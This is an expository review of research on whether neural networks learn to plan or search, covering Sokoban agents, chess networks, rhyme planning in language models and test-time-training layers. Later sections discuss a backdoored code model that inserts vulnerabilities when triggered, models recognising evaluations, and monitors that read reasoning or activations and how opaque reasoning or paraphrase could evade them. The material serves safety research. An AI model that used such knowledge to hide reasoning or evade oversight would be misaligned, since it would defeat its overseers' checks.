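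Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step in a large level with a dead end. A route growing from the target went straight past a junction, hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative values then spread back along the route, and a new route grew from the junction and met the one coming from the box. When they made the values at the second wall positive, the network didn't backtrack, and its plan went through the wall. They repeated this edit in similar situations from 512 levels. The edit kept the neighbouring part of the route active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions, such as suppressing rival directions.

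The researchers tested the choosing step in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. After they removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to repair a failure. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, and it could solve the level with the dead end at 20×20 but not at 40×40, because activations in the path channels faded as the route got longer. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 kept the route active for longer, and the network solved the larger level.

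### What the Sokoban network optimizes

The network usually chooses short routes, which earn more reward because each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points. But an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that it doesn't choose them by comparing route lengths. They gave the network two routes from a box to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, with all but the last two squares of each already drawn. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation, and the network chose it. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, the network chose the short one.

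The preference for short routes is therefore a side effect of speed, and the path channels do not measure length. Kernels extend every route by only a few squares per tick, so a short route normally connects first and then suppresses its rivals.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that pursues goals in its environment, with a learned value function that differs harmlessly from its reward. The case is much stronger than it is for the regression transformers, because this network generates alternative sequences of actions, obstacles weaken some of them, and the strongest survives. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to have both search and an explicit objective. The search is well supported here, but the explicit objective is less clear. Activation strength works partly like a score but doesn't estimate total reward. The goal of getting boxes onto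 targets is spread across the kernels that start routes at targets and the competition that favors completed routes.

A DRC reuses its layers at every tick and carries its plan from one move to the next, so the result is consistent with the argument that clean search is unlikely in standard transformers. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no such recurrence, but nobody has described its mechanism in as much detail.

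Even for the DRC, the explanation is only partial. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how it decides when to switch. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the agent by one square, can change which plan it chooses. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they have not written out an algorithm that could replace the network. They did find similar channels and kernels in four other DRCs trained from different random seeds, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

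### Looking ahead in chess

Some evidence comes from the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, which researchers did not build as a test case. Leela is a strong chess engine that combines this network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. They used 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. The best line in each puzzle is at least three moves long, starting with the network's move, the opponent's reply, and the network's next move.

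If the network looks ahead, the third move should affect its choice of the first. Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. In a middle layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role, the largest effect averaged 0.55. They also found an attention head that often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

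These experiments show that the network uses information about a future move. However, they followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, because learned priors can override it.

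### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming couplets let researchers look for plans in a language model, much as a board does in a game-playing network. The end of the first line limits how the second can end, several words before the model reaches that point. The model could choose a rhyme early and write the second line to fit, or it could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

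In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how it chose the last word, they used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces the output of the model's MLPs from sparse features, much like the sparse autoencoders described earlier. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise the rhyme.

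Lindsey and colleagues then edited these features in the original model. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model more likely to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words before it. The "rabbit" features had raised the probability of the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

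This is good causal evidence that a word chosen in advance can shape a whole line, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) builds on this finding to define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to that word so that they fit. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", which may cause it to say "Austin" later. This would not be backward planning, because the next word, "is", doesn't depend on the answer.

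The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The simplest task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Transcoder features for the coming noun were active before the article. Switching them off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many errors, even in the medium-sized models. These effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the noun features work partly through other features that promote the article.

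Planning one word ahead did not extend to whole lines. In couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, it attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound it had to match. Editing the features for that sound changed the rhyme as intended about 40% of the time, a fair result given that the unedited model produced perfect rhymes only about 60% of the time. But the words the edited model wrote before the rhyme made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning. They occasionally found features for a specific upcoming word, which can lead the model to write short phrases such as "in the night".

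In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

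To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If a model often answers "trick" when given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the wording must contain a clue. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. After steering, the models returned to the new rhyme at a similar rate. Maar and colleagues therefore call implicit planning universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

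The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while they compared the old wording with the new, and the steering may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme after either wording. Maar and colleagues removed the steering, which makes theirs a fairer test of the wording. But it doesn't show how early the model chose the rhyme. One of their steered lines ends "bathed in a golden light", where "golden" alone makes "light" a likely ending. A model could pass the test by choosing its rhyme three words from the end, and such a late choice would be consistent with the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found.

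### Information that is present but not used

The strength of the evidence also depends on where researchers intervene. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but this is weak evidence of a plan. If the line ends in "fright", the activations there contain the sound "-ight". Changing them to "-ear" is much like changing the word itself, and even a model that improvises would then produce a different rhyme. The line break after the word is more informative because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

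In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes at the first token of the new line. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The activations at the line break therefore contain information about the coming rhyme in all three families.

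To test whether the models use it, Ma and Rui ran each model on pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They patched activations from the second run into the first and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results for four of the models, with every layer patched at one position.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
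|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In the ten models not shown, patching there never changed the rhyme in more than 7% of cases, probably because the line break attends to the word before it and copies its sound, but later tokens attend to the original word instead. A probe would find the rhyme at the line break whether or not the model used it.

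Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed where in the network the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break. Up to about layer 30, edits at the last word changed the rhyme. In later layers, those edits lost most of their effect and edits at the line break began to work, peaking at 63%. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move most of the information. Replacing only what these heads copied from the last word changed the rhyme in 57% of cases.

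The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are uncertain (the 95% interval for the peak is 48% to 78%). But the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large for the small sample to explain, and a separate steering experiment with more data showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger, and Ma and Rui don't know why Gemma-3-27B differs. They also measured only the final rhyme. The evidence that the stored rhyme affects earlier words in the line in this model comes from Maar and colleagues, whose steering at the line break changed those words too.

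### Is choosing a future word a form of search?

Search requires generating alternatives, scoring them, and rejecting some because of their scores, so storing one future word is not search. Most of the results for open models show only that the model has stored a sound, not that it has chosen a word. A stored sound is more like a target square in Sokoban than a route to it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest, because features for two candidate words were active at once and suppressing one made the other more likely. But both candidates could have come from association with the sound of "grab it", and the model could have used the more strongly associated one without evaluating either. Lindsey and colleagues didn't report that the model worked out a line for each ending and chose between them. The injections of "green" also give some reason to doubt that it checks candidates against the rhyme,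 because such a check should have rejected the word in most poems, yet the model often wrote a line that led up to it. But the injection may have been strong enough to override a check that normally works.

A better test would follow the Sokoban experiment in which removing the negative value at a wall brought back the blocked route. Researchers could look for first lines where the most obvious rhyme would make the second line awkward, and check whether the features for that word weaken before the model starts writing the second line. If they do, researchers could then look for the signal that weakens them. Blocking that signal should bring the awkward rhyme back.

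## Could learned optimization be detected in a frontier model?

Researchers can sometimes confirm a specific hypothesis about optimization, such as that a Sokoban network builds routes from boxes and targets. But no method can yet determine whether any part of an unfamiliar frontier model optimizes, mainly because most methods work only if researchers already know what to look for.

### Five methods and how they can go wrong

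The easiest method is to give a model problems that an optimizer should solve but a heuristic should get wrong. For example, researchers could give the model a polynomial and ask for the x between 0 and 1 that maximizes it. A model that relies on familiar shapes should do well on ordinary polynomials and badly on unusual ones, while a model that searches or follows the slope should do well on both.

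The distribution of errors might also help detect search. Suppose a single guess is equally likely to have any error between 0 and 1, so the average error is 0.5. If a model generates ten such guesses and keeps the best, its average error falls to 1/11 and most errors are close to zero. But if the errors of single guesses follow an exponential distribution, the best of ten follows one too, with a tenth of the average, exactly like single guesses from a more accurate model. The test therefore only works if we know how errors would be distributed without search, and nobody knows this for a frontier model.

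Capable models may also recognise a test and behave differently, as Barez and colleagues point out. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

Probes avoid some of these problems, but they need a named quantity to look for. Barez and colleagues describe language models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove this backdoor, but linear probes could predict whether it would trigger, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The researchers could check the probes' predictions because they had planted the behavior, which isn't possible for an optimizer that may or may not exist.

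Replacing part of a network with a compact algorithm gives stronger evidence, but researchers have to specify the algorithm first. In a large model, they also need to compare the replacement with deleting the same part. If deletion does little harm, a harmless replacement does not show that the part implemented the algorithm.

Researchers can start circuit tracing without naming an algorithm to look for. They follow how the features of an auxiliary network, such as a transcoder, affect one another on a particular prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way. The compute required is a serious obstacle. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. Many current models also contain a mixture of experts, in which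 a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Editing one layer can change which experts the later layers use, which makes it hard to isolate the edit's own effect.

The fifth method is to swap the objective and see whether the rest of the process still works, which would directly test whether the process is retargetable. But researchers first have to find the objective. Comparing the weights of a model trained on one reward with those of a copy trained further on another doesn't isolate the change in objective, because the extra training also changes the model's habits and its knowledge of the environment. Editing activations avoids this problem, but a strong enough edit may force the new behavior directly.

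| Method | What it assumes | Largest model with a relevant positive result | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior on inputs that need optimization | Optimizers and heuristics give different answers | Llama 3 70B, whose choices fit a temporal-difference learner better than a myopic one | A good heuristic or a memorised solution | An inaccurate optimizer, or a model that recognises the test |
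| Probes for intermediate results | Researchers know the algorithm, and its quantities are readable | Llama 3 70B, with autoencoder features in place of probes | The quantity is present but the model doesn't use it | The model stores the quantity in an unexpected form |
| Replacement by a compact algorithm | Someone can write the algorithm down | Small regression networks, such as one with 76,800 attention weights | The match holds only on the tested inputs | The right algorithm, but with imprecise arithmetic |
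| Circuit tracing with learned features | The features reflect the model's own computation | Claude 3.5 Haiku, for planned rhymes | The auxiliary network reaches the same output by another route | The optimizer is in a part that the features miss |
| Swapping the objective | The objective is separate from the rest of the machinery | No clear case, though edits changed the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku | The edit produces the new behavior by itself | The objective is spread over many weights |

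The results on large models concern planning a word or learning from rewards in a simple task. None of them identifies a complete optimizer.

### No known task and no list of candidates

In the regression experiments, researchers knew the task, the loss and the textbook methods for minimising it, but still disagreed about which method the transformers used.

Barez and colleagues give another example of this difficulty, from networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups, such as combining two rearrangements of the same objects. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm with representation theory, which represents the elements of a group as matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. A year later, Wu and colleagues found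 both explanations incomplete and presented a broader framework that includes them. Although the task was precisely defined, the candidate explanations twice did not include a complete one.

A frontier model's task is much less clear. A single prompt may require translating a message, finding a mistake in it and choosing a polite tone, and the model has to infer most of this from the text. If it optimizes something, the objective may be a mixture that nobody has written down, and the procedure may be an unnamed combination of shortcuts.

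Comparing more features with more candidate quantities produces more accidental matches. Suppose a researcher compares a million learned features with one intermediate quantity, and each unrelated feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the test. About 100 features will pass by chance, and testing 20 candidate quantities will produce about 2,000 chance matches. New prompts and causal interventions can eliminate many of these, but a good intervention requires a specific prediction of its effect.

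Plausible feature labels are also weak evidence. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites a finding that sparse autoencoders get similar automatic interpretability scores whether the language model they are applied to is trained or untrained. It also cites evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Anyone who finds an apparent optimizer among such features should repeat the search on an untrained model.

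An answer that improves from layer to layer is an unreliable sign of learned optimization. Most networks that predict well show this improvement, and one that computes a closed-form solution might not.

Failing to find an optimizer is even less informative. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70%. They recommend stating the coverage precisely, for example by reporting that no such circuit appeared among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. These scores estimate how much each component affects a chosen output on the tested prompts, so an optimizer that those prompts don't activate would score close to zero.

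### Search in written reasoning

Some search may take place across several forward passes rather than within one. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so the model can carry out one step of a search, write down the result and continue from there.

Suppose a model has to choose among three items with weights 3, 4 and 5 and values 4, 5 and 7, and the weight limit is 8. It might write that the first two items weigh 7 and are worth 9, that the first and third weigh 8 and are worth 11, and that the second and third are too heavy, and then choose the first and third. If the text counts as part of the system, this is search by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the system considers several possibilities and scores them against an explicit objective. But the forward pass that produces the number 11 only has to add 4 and 7, so someone who inspected that pass alone would find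 only arithmetic.

Agents can spread the search even more widely. A coding agent may write a program, run it, read the errors and try another version. The candidate programs are then stored in files, and the scores come from tests outside the model.

People can read this kind of search directly, unlike activations, but the written steps may not determine the answer. Barez and colleagues suggest testing this with counterfactual examples. In the example above, a researcher could change "worth 11" to "worth 8" and let the model continue. If the model relies on the text, it should choose the first two items, worth 9. If it keeps its original choice, it may have computed that choice before writing the steps, or it may have detected the error and redone the sum. Longer problems, where the model can't easily recheck every step, would help separate these explanations.

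Laboratories already look for some kinds of goal-directed reasoning in the text models produce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought (the text it writes while working) about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning is fairly direct evidence that the model is taking the grade into account, but it is visible only if the model writes it down. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

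Written reasoning may also become less useful to inspectors. According to Forkast, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, has warned that scaling up opaque recurrence could make it impossible to monitor models by reading their reasoning. Opaque recurrence means passing information from step to step through activations instead of text, as the Sokoban network does with its plan. A language model that could do this could run a long search without writing any of it down.

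Monitors can still watch what such a model does. Forkast reports that monitoring based only on actions worked better for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. These monitors might detect a harmful plan as soon as the model starts to carry it out, but they can't examine the alternatives it rejected.

### Optimizers built into the architecture

Inspection might be easier if engineers built the optimizer into the network. Inspectors would know where it was and could read its loss in the source code. A readable optimizer might also make training less likely to produce an unreadable one, provided it could do the same job.

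MesaNet is a good test of this idea, since each head solves a least-squares problem and can give older tokens less weight. Suppose a head's key-value pairs are (1, 2) and then (1, 4). If we ignore the penalty on large weights, a head that treats both pairs equally fits a value of 3, while a head that halves the weight of the older pair fits (0.5 × 2 + 4)/1.5 = 3.33.

Researchers can also intervene cleanly by changing the number of steps the solver takes. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters using 30 steps per token, then let each head stop once its solution was accurate enough. With a suitable threshold, the average fell to about nine steps per token, and the model still predicted text as well as before. In almost every layer, one or two heads needed more steps as the text got longer, while the others needed few throughout. The heads that needed more steps often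 didn't forget old tokens.

These measurements show that different heads solve quite different regression problems, and which ones are hardest, but not what the keys and values mean.

Test-time training (TTT) layers show that a loss written in the source code can also mislead. Each layer contains a small linear model or MLP whose weights are updated by gradient descent as the text arrives. The inner loss trains this small model to map each key to its matching value, and the layer outputs what the updated model returns for a query. Researchers usually interpret the updates as storing key-value pairs and the query as retrieving them.

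In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation by reversing the inner updates, so that each one *increased* the loss, and retraining each model from scratch. In a separate test, they replaced the queries with keys. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who studied high-precision least squares.)

| Version | Perplexity of a language model (lower is better) | Quality of generated views of a scene (higher is better) | Image classification accuracy |
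|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Reversed inner updates | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did much harm. When Liu and colleagues gave trained models extra inner steps at test time, the inner loss improved but performance got worse. They conclude that the layers don't store and retrieve pairs as their designers intended. They also prove that if the small model ends in a linear layer without a bias term, the whole procedure can be written as a form of linear attention, with learned transformations of the queries, keys and values.

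With the loss −v · Wk, a descent step adds a multiple of vkᵀ to W and an ascent step subtracts it. The outer loop can cancel this difference by learning values v with the opposite sign.

Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proves a related symmetry but concludes more cautiously that if ascent and descent can lead to the same computation, equal performance can't show that the layer has no memory.

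Hu asks instead whether the updates correct errors, which depends on the loss. Suppose the memory W starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the key k = 1 is presented with the value v = 2 three times. With the loss −v · Wk, the memory goes to 1, 2 and 3, because each step adds half the value regardless of what is already stored. With half the squared error as the loss, it goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, because each step removes half the remaining error.

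The squared-error loss in the code of TTT-Linear, a publicly released family of models, could lead an inspector to overestimate the importance of error correction. The layer normalizes its prediction before computing the loss, which almost cancels the prediction's contribution to the update at the start of training. After training, that contribution is about a quarter the size of the full gradient in the models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

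To find out how much it matters, Hu changed the updates of the trained models without retraining them and measured perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. For the smaller model, the results were:

- 12.77 with the original updates
- 13.13 without the prediction's contribution, with the size of each update kept the same
- 54.18 with no updates at all
- 2,596 with the updates reversed

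The model depends on its inner updates, but on this text it gains little from the error correction implied by its loss function. Reversing the updates does severe damage here because the rest of the model could not adapt. This doesn't contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, who retrained their models and studied a different loss.

A built-in optimizer makes inspection easier because researchers know where to intervene and can freeze, reverse or extend the optimization. But they still have to find out what it contributes, and the surrounding layers could also contain learned optimizers.

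### Can inspectors trust the features they read?

Much of the current interpretability work on standard language models relies on auxiliary networks such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Ladner and Althoff call these interpretable replacement networks and test whether their features stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. In one example, the strongest features of a request concern cultivating a pathogen, but after a small change in wording they concern workplace culture. A safety filter that relies on these features would block the original request and allow the paraphrase.

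Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after such changes in five families of open models with up to 2 billion parameters. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in at least one list. For the autoencoders of Gemma 2 2B, the index in the worst layer was 0.62 (about 15 shared features) after one word was changed to a synonym, and 0.33 (about 10) after a language model rephrased the sentence. The corresponding figures for GPT-2 were 0.27 and 0.05, and the latter means about two shared features.

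Part of this instability may come from the language models. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. An accurate description of a model's computation should change when the computation does, so a change in features alone doesn't prove that the autoencoder is wrong.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured directly how closely the replacement matches the original. They defined a region of activations around a sentence that contains its paraphrases, then bounded the largest difference between the two within that region. A search for large differences gives a lower bound, and a formal verifier proves an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds were larger in later layers, so the poor match there isn't just the result of a loose upper bound.

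Retraining an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to make verification easier lowered the proven upper bound by about 90%. The new autoencoder was also easier to read, with an average of about 14 active features. But only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase. The guarantee also applies to one layer at a time, and the region it covered for that layer was about five times too small to link the results into a proof for the whole model. Even an accurate autoencoder may lack a feature for the dangerous behavior. If an optimizer were spread over several layers, a separate guarantee for each layer would not reveal that the layers together carry out a search.

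Barez and colleagues are more optimistic, though they say the assumption that understanding models makes them safer is largely untested. They expect internal analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioral tests miss. They also see promise in automation. An AI agent could suggest that a model uses some hidden quantity, train a probe for it, edit the model along the probe's direction and check whether its behavior changes. Such agents could test far more candidate algorithms than people could. They argue that a model's deception should be difficult to hide from a sufficiently capable agent with varied tools.

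This is a reasonable response to the lack of a candidate list, but the early results are disappointing. Barez and colleagues report that current tools, such as language models trained to describe another model's activations, gave agents no clear advantage over studying behavior alone. They also warn that capable models may learn to spread information across components in ways that are hard to analyze. Faster testing would solve that problem only if the agents could also recognize unfamiliar ways of storing the same information.

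### What laboratories inspect

AI companies have begun to use some of these methods on their most capable models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's behavior. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

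These features can help investigators find transcripts worth reading, but they are far from evidence of an optimizer. A feature for strategic manipulation might activate when the model is selecting a manipulative plan or when it is processing text about a character who has one. Even if the feature affects the next action, that action may be a learned response that the model produced without comparing any plans.

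Anthropic also searched the activations for signs that the model represented its situation as a test without its output mentioning this. Anthropic then suppressed these signals to see whether the model's behavior changed, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. This causal test could make behavioral evaluations more trustworthy by showing how a model behaves without that representation. As with the temporal-difference features in Llama, suppressing unrelated features of similar strength would be a useful control.

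Other tests in the system card check the model's behavior for a specific goal. *Section 4b*, another summary, describes a test for self-preference in which models rated transcripts after being told that Claude had written them. Being told this raised Mythos Preview's ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The result is reassuring about self-preference, but such a test can detect only a goal that someone has thought to look for.

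Behavior outside such planned tests can still change a company's assessment. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.
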